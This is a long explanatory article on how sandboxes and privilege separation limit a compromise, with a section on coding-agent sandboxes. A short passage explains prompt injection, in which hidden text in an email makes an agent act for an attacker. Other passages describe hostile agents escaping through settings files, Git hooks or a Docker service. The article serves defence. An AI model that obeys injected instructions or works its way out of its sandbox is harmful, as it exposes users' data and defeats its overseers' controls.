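# How sandboxes and walled gardens limit the spread of a compromise, and how AI tools with broad access weaken them

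## Compromise, reach and the purpose of isolation

In computer security, isolation means dividing a system into parts so that an attacker who takes over one part gains as little access as possible to the rest. Sandboxes and walled gardens are its most familiar forms, and most people use both every day on their phones. Much of the underlying theory dates from the early 1970s, when users who had no reason to trust one another were starting to share large computers.

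Suppose a photo viewer has a flaw in its image decoder that lets an attacker take control of it with a malformed file. If every program on the machine can read every file, the attacker can also read the user's tax returns, mail archive and saved passwords. The same attack still works if the viewer can read only its own photos, but then the attacker gets only those photos. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) makes this point with the card game Solitaire. The game needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, yet on all the widely deployed operating systems of the time it ran with all of its user's permissions. It could have searched the user's email without breaking any of the system's rules. Miller and Shapiro did not count this as a bug in the usual sense, since each operating system was working as specified.

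A component is a part of a system that an attacker can take over separately, such as an app, a process (a running program with its own memory), a browser tab or an AI agent. A component is compromised when it acts for an attacker or otherwise against its owner's wishes. This includes programs that were malicious from the start and programs that do damage because they malfunction, since a wall around the component works the same way in all these cases. The reach of a compromised component, which many engineers call its "blast radius", is everything it can read, change or cause to happen, directly or through others.

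A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists separate definitions based on small programs in web pages, "mobile code" in general and whole operating systems that share a machine. In *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, Maass and colleagues (2016) collected 101 candidate papers from ten years of five leading conferences and found that 49 used the word and only 14 defined it clearly. Some of those definitions referred to isolation and others to enforcing a policy. Maass and colleagues concluded that both describe the same thing, with isolation as the aim and policy enforcement as the method. They preferred "encapsulation" to "isolation" because a sandboxed component usually has to cooperate with others to be useful, and this need for cooperation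 causes most of the difficulty.

A walled garden is a platform whose owner decides which programs users may install and what each may access. A sandbox limits what a program can do once it is running, whoever wrote it. *Appstore security* (2011), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the two separately among five lines of defence for smartphones. The sandbox gives an app only minimal privileges, while the "jail", or walled garden, restricts the phone to apps from designated stores. Each can partly compensate for the other's failures. If the store's reviewers admit a malicious photo viewer by mistake, the sandbox still keeps it from accessing the user's mail.

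### Principles for the walls

Systems need isolation because programs have exploitable flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that penetration exercises against many different general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and that no complete method existed for building a large system without such flaws. They offered eight design principles to reduce the number of flaws and the harm each could do. Of these, least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults bear most directly on reach.

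Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. It limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs an investigator has to audit after a privilege is misused. But the access a task needs depends on how the rest of the system hands over the work. Miller and Shapiro compared two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command *cp* receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it must have the right to open any file its user might name. The command *cat*, used with redirected input and output, receives two files that the user's command shell has already opened, and it could do the job with access to nothing else. Even under least privilege, *cp* therefore needs access to nearly everything, and careful permission settings can't change that unless the command itself is made to work differently.

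Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless some rule grants it, which makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice. If the designer forgets to grant a permission, a program stops working and someone soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden accesses breaks nothing and can go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder presented all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a departure from any of them as a reason to re-examine the design.

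Complete mediation needs a mechanism to check each access, and Anderson (1972) had already described one, the reference monitor, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, so Anderson had to assume that a hostile user would have a legitimate account and could write programs. The reference monitor compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required that no program be able to tamper with the mechanism, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

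Anderson showed how a real system, the Honeywell 635, failed all three. A hardware register acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call the supervisor, the core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the supervisor itself as the reference monitor would not solve the problem, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had succeeded against it.

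The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. On the Honeywell machine it included nearly the whole operating system. For the confined photo viewer it includes the processor, the core of the phone's operating system and whatever service hands over the pictures, but not the viewer itself. Users no longer have to trust the image decoder, a considerable gain because decoders are complex programs that process files from strangers. Maass and colleagues described sandboxing as a trade in which people vet a relatively simple sandbox instead of the program inside it, which is too complicated to vet. This works only while the sandbox stays simple. A flaw in the trusted computing base can break every isolation boundary that depends on it at once.

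### The confinement problem

The reference monitor controls what a program can access, but not what the program does with data it is allowed to have. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its work, but the customer needs a way to be sure that it does not also pass the data to the service's owner. Unlike wrong results, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence on which to base a complaint.

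Lampson listed ways the service could leak the data. It could keep the data until the service's owner next called it, write the data to a file that the owner could read, or send a message to another program. It could encode a few bits in the bill. It could use the system's file locks as a signal, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read a message in the slowdowns. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for channels of this last sort, which nobody intended for communication.

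Total isolation, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program, prevents all of these leaks if the program also keeps no memory between calls. Lampson called this rule impractical, since even reading a file or taking a turn on the processor involves the supervisor. Under the weaker, transitive rule that replaced it, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The trusted programs, above all the supervisor, must then block every channel, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, the customer can accept a bound on how much data it carries.

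The photo viewer that can read only photos satisfies least privilege but may still fail Lampson's test of confinement. If it has an open network connection, an attacker who controls the viewer can send the photos anywhere. A sandbox may restrict what a program can read without restricting where it can send data, or the reverse.

### Permission and authority

Programs also act through other programs, and a list of permissions does not show this. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission, what a component may do directly, from authority, what it can bring about directly or through others. In Miller's example, a program named Alice has permission to write to a system file that holds account details. A second program, Bob, does not, but it has permission to send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob requests to the file. Bob therefore has authority to write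 to the file. An auditor who looks up Bob's permissions will find nothing wrong, and the reference monitor will approve every step, because the rules allow each access. The effect on the file is the same whether Alice is a willing proxy or a confused deputy, a component tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Reach therefore depends on authority, which is harder to establish than permissions. Miller compared several ways to estimate it. Looking up current permissions is easy but unsafe, for the reason just given. Working out exactly what Bob could ever bring about is intractable, because it depends on how every program in between will behave. A cautious analyst can instead assume that every program will pass along anything it can, and follow the connections. This estimate is easy to compute and never misses a danger, but it classes many harmless arrangements as dangerous,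 such as one in which Alice is a program that only lets Bob change his own entry. Including the known behaviour of a few well-understood programs like Alice makes the estimate tighter and keeps it safe. Most practical isolation relies on this last method, which is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of those few programs.

Miller remarked that "least privilege" in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle could mean either least permission or least authority. Containing a compromise requires least authority.

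### A model of reach

The cautious estimate has a simple mathematical form. Draw each component as a node in a directed graph, and draw an arrow from one node to another whenever control of the first gives an attacker the data and powers of the second. The reach of a component is the set of nodes that one can get to from it by following arrows, with the component itself included. Write *p* for the probability that an outside attacker compromises a given component during a year, and *V* for the total value of everything within that component's reach. The expected yearly loss is the sum over all components:

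expected loss = *p*₁*V*₁ + *p*₂*V*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*V*ₙ

Suppose there are ten components, each worth 10 and each with a 2% chance of compromise in a year. If every component can reach all the others, any compromise puts the full 100 at risk, and the expected annual loss is 10 × 0.02 × 100 = 20. If the components are isolated, each compromise puts only 10 at risk, and the expected loss falls to 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 2. Isolation doesn't change the expected number of break-ins, which is one every five years. To achieve the same reduction without isolation, the owner would have to cut each component's chance of compromise from 2% to 0.2%.

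| Arrangement of the ten components | Average number within reach | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No connections | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 10 |
| One-way chain, each leading to the next | 5.5 | 11 |
| All connected | 10 | 20 |

The chain has nine arrows, and a compromise at its far end exposes only the last component. Adding an arrow from the last component back to the first turns the chain into a ring in which every component can reach every other, and the expected loss rises from 11 to 20. The number of connections is thus a poor guide to risk, because a single new link can do nearly as much harm as all the existing ones together. An AI agent with access to several components may add such links.

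The model has important limitations. It treats permission to read one file as full control. It also counts the same value twice if two components are compromised in the same year; counted once, the expected loss with everything connected is about 18.3 rather than 20. It assumes fixed probabilities, although attackers prefer the component with the greatest reach. Its most serious weakness is that it ignores shared flaws. If all ten components contain the same faulty code and an attacker can reach each of them from outside, they may all fail together, with a 2% chance each year of losing everything. The expected loss is then 2 with or without walls between them. Isolation reduces the loss when a compromise starts in one component and has to spread to the others.

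### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model itself only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it gives it a list of tools, such as tools for searching a mailbox, opening a web page or running a command. When the model's output requests a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context window, which is the text the model works from at each step. The model then produces its next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The context window also holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents and the results of earlier tool calls. The agent's permissions come from its tools and from the accounts and passwords those tools use, so an agent that can read mail, edit files and send messages has the reach of all three.

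Prompt injection is text, often hidden in content a model reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the week's mail, and one of the messages might contain instructions for the agent to do something else. Conventional programs usually keep their instructions apart from the data they process, so an attacker generally needs a flaw such as the one in the photo viewer to turn data into commands. In a context window, both are text in one sequence. Labels can mark which text came from the user and which from a stranger's email, and developers train models to respect these labels, but this is learned behaviour with none of the guarantees that Anderson asked of a reference monitor. If the injection succeeds, the agent is compromised in the full sense defined above, even though the attacker has altered none of its code and every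 tool works as designed. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

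## How a sandbox confines a program

Suppose an attacker controls a photo viewer whose owner wants it to use only the Photos folder, and the viewer tries to open a tax return in the Documents folder. A sandbox has to block this request before it reaches the disk. Sandboxes differ in what intercepts the request, what decides whether to allow it, and how much hardware and software must work correctly to block it reliably.

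### Separate memory and user accounts

A program cannot read a disk by itself. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, where instructions that control devices do not work. It runs the kernel, the core of the operating system, in a privileged mode. To open a file, the viewer makes a system call. It puts the operation's number and the memory address of the file's name in the processor's registers, then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode and starts the kernel's code. The kernel finds the file, checks the file's permissions against the user account the viewer runs under, and returns a handle for the open file or an error.

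The processor also keeps programs out of one another's memory. Each process has its own table that translates the addresses it uses into places in physical memory, and only the kernel can change the table. Unless the kernel has set up memory for them to share, no address the viewer can use refers to the mail program's memory.

These checks separate users better than they separate programs. The viewer runs under the same account that owns the tax return, so the kernel lets the viewer open it. Android avoids this problem by giving each app its own account, which makes the same check block the request. Because desktop users mostly run everything under one account, desktop sandboxes add another check.

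### Filters and access rules in the kernel

On Linux, seccomp lets a process install a small filter that the kernel runs at every later system call. The process cannot remove the filter. The filter reads the call's number and the raw contents of the registers, and it can let the call proceed, return an error, kill the process or refer the call to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

Seccomp cannot block only the tax return, because the register holds just the address of the file's name and the filter cannot read the name stored there. A supervisor can read the name, but if it then lets the call proceed, the kernel reads the name again, and another thread of the viewer may have changed it in between. Seccomp on its own can stop the viewer from opening any more files, but that would also stop it from opening photos.

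Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism, checks the file itself. Whoever starts the viewer gives the kernel a list of folders and the rights that apply in each, and the kernel applies the list to the file it has located. The viewer can't get around this check by swapping the file name, so its request for the tax return fails.

Wang and Zheng (2026) combined the two mechanisms in *Sandlock*, a sandbox for commands that AI agents run. The kernel alone enforces rules that are fixed in advance, using Landlock and seccomp. When a decision depends on a value that exists only at run time, such as the destination of a network connection, seccomp refers the call to a supervisor. The supervisor copies the value once, checks the copy and performs the operation itself, so a later change by the confined program has no effect. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule without the risk of such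 a change, Sandlock refuses the operation. In ten checks, including reads and writes outside the granted folders, connections to unlisted hosts and attempts to exceed a memory limit, Sandlock behaved as the policy required. These checks show that the rules work as written, but they don't measure how well the sandbox resists an attacker looking for a flaw in it.

The macOS counterpart is Seatbelt, whose rules are written in a small policy language. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) shows a simplified version of the policy that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, generates for it. The policy first denies everything, then allows all file reads but only allows writes under certain folders. A viewer confined this way could still read the tax return but could not alter it.

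With seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt, the kernel intercepts each request and normally also decides whether to allow it, so the whole kernel remains in the trusted computing base. Sandlock adds its supervisor to that base. Other designs, such as *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), protect the supervisor with a hardware boundary. A filter still reduces how much of the kernel an attacker can try to exploit. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites counts of 15 distinct system calls for a trivial Linux program and 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. It also cites a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs are in frequently used code, which suggests that blocking rarely used calls removes a disproportionately large share of the risk.

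### Containers and the shared kernel

Linux can also use namespaces to give a process its own view of a system resource, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network interfaces. If the viewer runs in a file namespace that contains only its own program files and the Photos folder, the kernel looks up the path to the tax return in that smaller tree and finds nothing. The viewer gets a "no such file" error, whereas Landlock would have returned "permission denied".

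A container combines namespaces, a private file tree, limits on memory and processor time, and usually a seccomp filter. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. Agache and colleagues consider the seccomp filter the most important security boundary among these parts.

Containers share the host's kernel because a container is only a group of ordinary processes for which that kernel keeps separate tables. Containers use few resources, since they don't have to boot a kernel of their own and the host can divide memory and processor time among them as it would among any other processes. But system calls from every container run the same kernel code with the same privileges. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running AI agents in small virtual machines, states that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. In the graph from the previous section, an exploitable kernel bug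 adds an arrow from each container to the kernel, which has arrows to everything else on the machine.

Operators can tighten the seccomp filter, but some software then stops working. The Ubuntu installation that needs 224 system calls also needs 52 different device-control commands, along with special files through which the kernel reports on itself. Agache and colleagues cite two vulnerabilities, from 2017 and 2018, to show how hard it is to stop these files from leaking information between containers. Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short programs for customers, at first used containers to separate programs belonging to one customer, and virtual machines, which isolate more strongly, to separate customers from one another.

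### A second kernel in an ordinary process

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another kernel between the program and the host. Its core is a process called the Sentry, which implements most Linux system calls itself. Google Cloud describes it as a kernel that runs as a normal, unprivileged process. When the viewer makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it, so the viewer's request never reaches the host kernel in its original form.

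The Sentry can't open host files either. According to gVisor's own description, a separate process called the Gofer opens them and passes them to the Sentry. To open a picture in the Photos folder, the viewer sends a request to the Sentry, the Sentry sends one to the Gofer, and the Gofer sends one to the host kernel. The tax return is outside the folders set up for the sandbox, so a request for it fails inside gVisor.

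To escape through the kernel, an attacker now has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that the Sentry can reach. A seccomp filter makes the second step harder by limiting the Sentry's own calls to the host. The trusted computing base still includes the host kernel, but the confined program can no longer send it arbitrary calls.

The extra layers use time and memory. gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates overhead that comes from the design, such as the longer path of each system call, from overhead that arises because its younger code is less optimised than Linux. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined several sources of overhead, including file opens through the Gofer, but its results describe an early version of gVisor. *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a faster way for gVisor to intercept system calls.

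Later figures depend heavily on the workload. The financial technology company Ant reported that 70% of its applications on gVisor ran with less than 1% overhead and another 25% with less than 3% (gVisor, 2021). Its engineers credited these results to their own work on gVisor's bottlenecks and to improvements from the wider gVisor community. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare, gives overheads of about 20 to 40% for sequential file reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds for opening a network connection.

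### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own complete operating system kernel, the guest kernel, and the viewer makes its system call to that kernel. The guest kernel searches the virtual machine's disk for the tax return and does not find it, because the file is on the host's disk.

A virtual machine's design treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so the isolation has to hold even if an attacker takes over that kernel. The attacker can then read every block of the virtual disk, but that disk is only a file or storage area on the host. A program called the virtual machine monitor turns each request for a block into a read from that file or area. The request identifies data by block number, so it cannot specify a file in the host's Documents folder. The processor's virtualization hardware keeps the guest out of the host's memory and passes control to the host when the guest attempts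 something it may not do directly.

The hardware, the monitor and the host software that supports them must all work correctly. Together they can contain a lot of code. Agache and colleagues counted more than 1.4 million lines in QEMU, a widely used monitor, and another 120,000 in KVM, the part of Linux that manages virtualization. Their monitor, Firecracker, which Amazon built for Lambda and a related service, replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Firecracker is smaller mostly because it leaves out features such as a BIOS, USB and emulation of old devices, and it can't start Windows.

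Firecracker still relies on the host's Linux kernel to access disks and allocate processor time, and Agache and colleagues accept that this enlarges the trusted base. It improves on a container because the guest reaches the host kernel through a few simple virtual devices. The guest's kernel can offer all its usual system calls without exposing the same calls on the host, so the operator doesn't have to choose between compatibility and a strict filter.

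Small virtual machines of this kind are called microVMs. Firecracker starts application code in less than 125 milliseconds, while conventional virtual machines typically take seconds to start. It adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead per machine and can create up to 150 machines per second on one host.

### Isolation in the program's own code

A sandbox can also confine a program without relying on the processor to separate its memory. In software fault isolation, a technique from 1993, the compiler adds instructions before each memory write to force the address into a region reserved for that program. Suppose the viewer's region contains the addresses that begin with 20 in hexadecimal. If the viewer tries to write to address 35123456, the added instructions replace the first two digits, and the write goes to 20123456. The viewer may damage its own data, but not data outside its region.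 Before the code runs, a checker inspects it and rejects it if it lacks the added instructions or contains a direct system call.

WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that all major browsers run, has similar limits built in. A WebAssembly program addresses its memory as positions in an array, and the runtime (the software that executes the program) makes sure each access falls inside the array. The format has no instruction for a system call, so a program can affect the outside world only through functions the host software supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the viewer cannot request the tax return. If the host supplies one that works only in Photos, that function rejects the request.

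The trusted base here is the runtime (including its compiler), every function the host supplies, and the system underneath. Several programs can share one process, so starting another takes very little work. Agache and colleagues rejected language-level isolation for Lambda because customers had to be able to run any Linux program, including ones already compiled. They were also concerned about side-channel attacks such as Spectre, in which a program uses traces left by the processor's speculative execution to infer the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read. These attacks are more dangerous when the attacker and the victim share a process.

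### What each kind costs

| Kind | What must work correctly | Start-up | Running cost | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Host kernel and the programs that run with its highest privileges | That of an ordinary process | Negligible | Phone apps, server programs |
| Kernel filters and access rules | Host kernel and any supervisor | About 5 ms added in Sandlock (Wang and Zheng) | Redis database at normal speed, within measurement noise | Commands run by coding agents |
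| Container | Host kernel and container software | About 300 ms for Docker (Wang and Zheng) | Redis at about 76% of normal speed | Packaging and running server software |
| User-space kernel | gVisor, and the host kernel behind it | About 200 ms (Wang and Zheng) | Under 1% for most of Ant's applications, 20–40% for sequential file reads in *Caging the Agents* | Less trusted code in containers |
| MicroVM | Virtualization hardware, monitor and supporting host kernel | Under 125 ms for Firecracker (Agache and colleagues) | Under 5 MB of extra memory each | Cloud functions, hosted agent sandboxes |
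| Language-level isolation | Runtime or code checker, and the functions the host supplies | No new process or kernel needed | Depends on the added memory checks | Web pages, plug-ins |

The figures come from different machines and don't all measure the same thing. Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock and Docker on one workstation, but their values for gVisor and other tools are approximate entries in a feature comparison. The table therefore doesn't show that a microVM always starts faster than a container.

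The figures also exclude much of what users wait for. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to loading the libraries and datasets that a script needs, and proposes starting from saved snapshots that already contain most of them. For AI agents, the model is often slower than the sandbox. *Caging the Agents* puts a single model response at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so a few milliseconds for a network connection hardly matter.

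Start-up time matters when an agent runs many short commands. At thirty commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would take about 9 seconds of every minute, while Sandlock would add 0.15 seconds. Keeping one sandbox open for the whole session removes most of the difference, but the sandbox then accumulates files and passwords from earlier work that an attacker could use. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends destroying and rebuilding sandboxes for this reason. It also recommends full virtualization for agents, because they run arbitrary code by design and can use it to attack a shared kernel directly. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM when mutually hostile customers share a machine.

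### Denying by default

All these mechanisms enforce a policy that someone has to write. Denying every action the policy doesn't explicitly allow follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A policy that instead lists forbidden actions and allows the rest won't block a dangerous action its author didn't think of.

For the photo viewer, a rule against opening the Documents folder would stop the request for the tax return, but it would not protect a copy in a backup folder or attached to an old email. A rule that allows only Photos protects the original and all of these copies, including any that the rule's writer did not know about. This kind of rule also covers things added later. In Codex, for example, an administrator can list the permission profiles that users may choose, and OpenAI's *Permissions* specifies that any profile missing from the list is denied, even one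 introduced in a future version.

Lists of forbidden actions are also weak because a program can often do the same thing under another name. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a rule that blocks a command by name, because hostile code can rename the tool or include its own version of it. Limiting which network destinations the program can reach works whichever tool makes the connection.

Denying by default makes legitimate work fail whenever whoever writes the policy forgets to allow something it needs, and real sandboxes often combine this approach with blocking only listed items. Sandlock denies files and network destinations by default, but its seccomp filter blocks only the system calls on a list. A dangerous call added to a later version of Linux could therefore get past the filter until someone extended the list. The example profile in OpenAI's documentation makes a project folder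 writable but denies access to files ending in ".env", which often contain passwords. That rule is useful, but it doesn't protect a password saved under a different file name.

NVIDIA proposes a middle ground with four tiers of access rules. The organisation blocks access to its most sensitive files, and users cannot override the block. The agent may freely read and write files in its own project folder, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions allow other access the agent is known to need. Everything else is denied unless the user approves it, and NVIDIA recommends asking for approval each time because an attacker could later exploit a saved approval.

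### The default sandbox of a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer and does much of its work through shell commands, the typed commands that start programs such as compilers and test suites. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 describes a sandbox for these commands that is off by default. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap, a tool that builds namespaces for a single command, on Linux. On Windows, it runs only inside the Linux environment that Windows provides.

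With the sandbox on and no further settings, a command meets the following limits.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a file in the project folder | Allowed |
| Change the agent's settings or certain Git files in that folder | Refused |
| Write elsewhere in the user's home folder | Refused |
| Read a file elsewhere, such as a tax return or password file | Allowed, with a few exceptions |
| Connect to a host that is not on the allowed list | Held for a decision |
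| Send network traffic that is not TCP | Refused |

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets a command read files throughout the machine but write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. If the program in the running example were a Claude Code command, it could read the tax return. The sandbox relies on its network rules to keep what a command reads from leaving the machine.

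A user can change this. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the documentation, gives a configuration that denies reads throughout the home folder and then allows them again in the project. The second rule uses a relative path, so it has to be in the project's settings file. If it were in the user's personal settings, it would refer to a different folder, and commands could no longer read the project at all. The user would notice this mistake at once and nothing would leak, which is how Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mistakes to turn out.

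Protecting certain files inside the project folder guards against a delayed escape. Claude Code loads settings from the project, and some of them make it run programs outside the sandbox. If a confined command could edit those settings, it could give itself more access the next time they took effect. Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, pose the same danger. The protection can be lifted only by turning off the file rules altogether, not by adding such a path to the list of writable folders.

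On Linux, the sandbox runs each command in a network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks direct connections. Commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for them. The proxy checks each requested host name against a list of allowed hosts, which starts out empty. It normally asks the user about each new host, but in the mode that skips all permission prompts, it lets unlisted hosts through unless the user has set a strict list. It also blocks any host name that leads only to the machine's own addresses or to the special address where cloud servers often keep credentials. Programs that can't use a proxy, such as most database drivers, fail to connect.

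Every process that a sandboxed command starts inherits its file and network limits. If the agent runs a test suite that starts Python, which then starts an installation script, the script can write only where the first command could. NVIDIA points out that checks inside the agent's own software can't achieve this, because they can examine a command before it starts but can't control what the resulting program does or what other programs it starts.

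Subprocesses also inherit environment variables, which are short pieces of text that programs pass to the programs they start. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in these variables. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to remove, but a user can name variables to delete or to replace with placeholders. If a variable is replaced with a placeholder, the proxy puts the real value into requests to approved hosts.

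The limits pass from a parent process to its children, so they do not affect a program that was already running outside the sandbox, such as Docker's background service. A confined command that can send requests to that service has, in Miller's terms, authority over the host beyond its own permissions. On Linux, blocking this kind of local connection requires an optional seccomp filter that the user has to install.

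Much of Claude Code itself also runs outside the sandbox. Its built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a rule that stops a sandboxed command from reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool. Helper programs that Claude Code starts for other purposes run with the user's full access. To confine all of it, the user has to run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

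If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. The *failIfUnavailable* setting makes it exit instead. Sandlock is stricter than this default and refuses to run on a version of Linux too old to enforce its rules.

Codex has different defaults. Its sandbox is on from the start, with network access turned off and writes limited to the project and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Git's data and the agent's own configuration stay read-only. The policy Vaughan shows still allows reads everywhere, as Claude Code does. A Docker product that runs agents in microVMs blocks all outgoing TCP traffic unless a rule allows the destination, according to Docker's *Default security posture*.

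### SideKernel

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) runs the whole coding agent in a microVM on a Mac. In a small survey that preceded the work, 38% of coding-agent users currently had a sandbox. SideKernel was designed to be strong enough to contain a hostile agent and convenient enough that people would leave it on. Its monitor uses Apple's virtualization framework to start a reduced Linux kernel with an Ubuntu file system. A small program inside the virtual machine connects the user's current folder and handles communication with the Mac.

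The agent can read, change or destroy anything in that folder, a risk Prasakis accepted because users expect a coding agent to work there. Other files on the Mac are absent from the virtual machine. If the agent needs one, it runs a command called *sk-drop* with the file's path, and macOS prompts the user for approval. SideKernel makes the file available inside the virtual machine only after the user approves. If the agent requested the tax return, the user could therefore allow or refuse it, whereas an ordinary virtual machine would return an error that the file doesn't exist.

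The agent's login details stay on the Mac, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests to the model. During a first login inside the virtual machine, they exist there briefly until SideKernel moves them to the Mac's password store. A network switch can block all outside traffic except to Anthropic's model service, and restoring the connection requires the user's approval. The user cannot yet add other destinations to the exception. When the agent opens a network port, SideKernel automatically forwards it to the Mac, which is convenient for developers but lets a hostile agent offer a malicious service there. Prasakis acknowledges that, for convenience, the design denies access by default only in some cases.

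Prasakis tested whether SideKernel and four other microVM sandboxes had built-in support for 23 tasks, such as sharing files, controlling the network and keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel and Docker's product each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis also developed SideKernel, and the tasks came from complaints in the survey that had guided its design, so the score is better evidence that SideKernel is convenient than that it is secure. SideKernel has had no formal security review. Prasakis did not measure its start-up time or runtime overhead, and Firecracker's figures can't be used instead because SideKernel uses a different monitor on different hardware.

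## How isolated components work together

A photo viewer with no connections to the rest of the system could not load or display a photo. Every useful sandbox therefore has openings, and an attacker who controls the confined program can use them too. Many of these openings lead to a broker, a more privileged component that carries out selected requests for a confined one. For example, gVisor's Gofer opens files for confined programs, and a proxy makes network connections for Claude Code's commands. What a compromised component can reach depends largely on which requests its broker accepts.

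### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server has to use the machine's private key, check passwords and start a session under the account of whoever logs in. On Unix these jobs need the superuser account, which can do almost anything on the machine. The server used to handle each connection in one process with superuser rights, which also parsed data from users who had not yet logged in. A single flaw in the parsing code could give anyone who could connect full control of the machine.

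In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split a privileged server process in two. A monitor keeps the superuser rights, and a child process with almost no rights handles the network traffic. Before the user logs in, the child runs under an account that nothing else uses, and the only folder it can access is empty and read-only. It sends the monitor a request for anything that needs more rights.

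| Stage | What the child requests | What the monitor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up encryption | Numbers from a file the child cannot open | Suitable numbers |
| Proving the server's identity | A signature on a summary of the exchange | The signature, never the private key |
| Naming the user | Whether this user may log in | Yes or no |
| Checking the password | Whether the password is correct | Yes or no |
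| Starting the session | A process with the user's rights | A new child under the user's account |
| Opening a terminal | A terminal device | An open handle for it |

The monitor tracks the login's progress and accepts only requests that belong to the current stage. If it receives any other request, it shuts down. A compromised child can't skip the password check, because the monitor performs the check and keeps the result itself. The child can't obtain the private key either, because no request returns it.

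Starting the session is the hardest step, because Unix lets only the superuser switch a process to another account. The old child packs its encryption keys, counters and unsent data and then exits. The monitor starts a new child under the user's account, and the new child unpacks the data. The monitor does not interpret the packed data, so an attacker who corrupted it cannot use it to take over the monitor.

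A sandbox around the whole server could not make the same distinction, because it could not detect whether a user had logged in. It would have to permit everything a logged-in user might need at all times.

The split changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones, with no noticeable effect on speed. About two thirds of the code, including libraries, now ran without special rights, so Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future flaws would not give an attacker superuser rights. They called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate because it depended on flaws being spread evenly through the code.

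"Preventing Privilege Escalation" describes privilege separation in OpenSSH, which splits the program into privileged and unprivileged processes. The paper examines five known flaws that had let attackers become superuser, and concludes that privilege separation would have contained all five. These judgements are retrospective, and no attacker tested them, but some of the flaws came to light only after the privilege-separated version existed, so its designers could not have shaped it around them. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

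An attacker who controls the child process can still open network connections from the machine, or send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of finding a flaw. Provos and colleagues therefore kept the list of requests short and recommended taking particular care when auditing the code that handles them.

### The browser and its renderer

Web browsers routinely run code from strangers, and until about 2008 most did so in a single process with the user's full rights. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built, divides the work in a similar way to OpenSSH. A sandboxed process called the renderer interprets web pages, decodes images and runs scripts. The browser process, which has the user's rights, handles the disk, network, screen and saved passwords. Roughly speaking,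 each tab has its own renderer.

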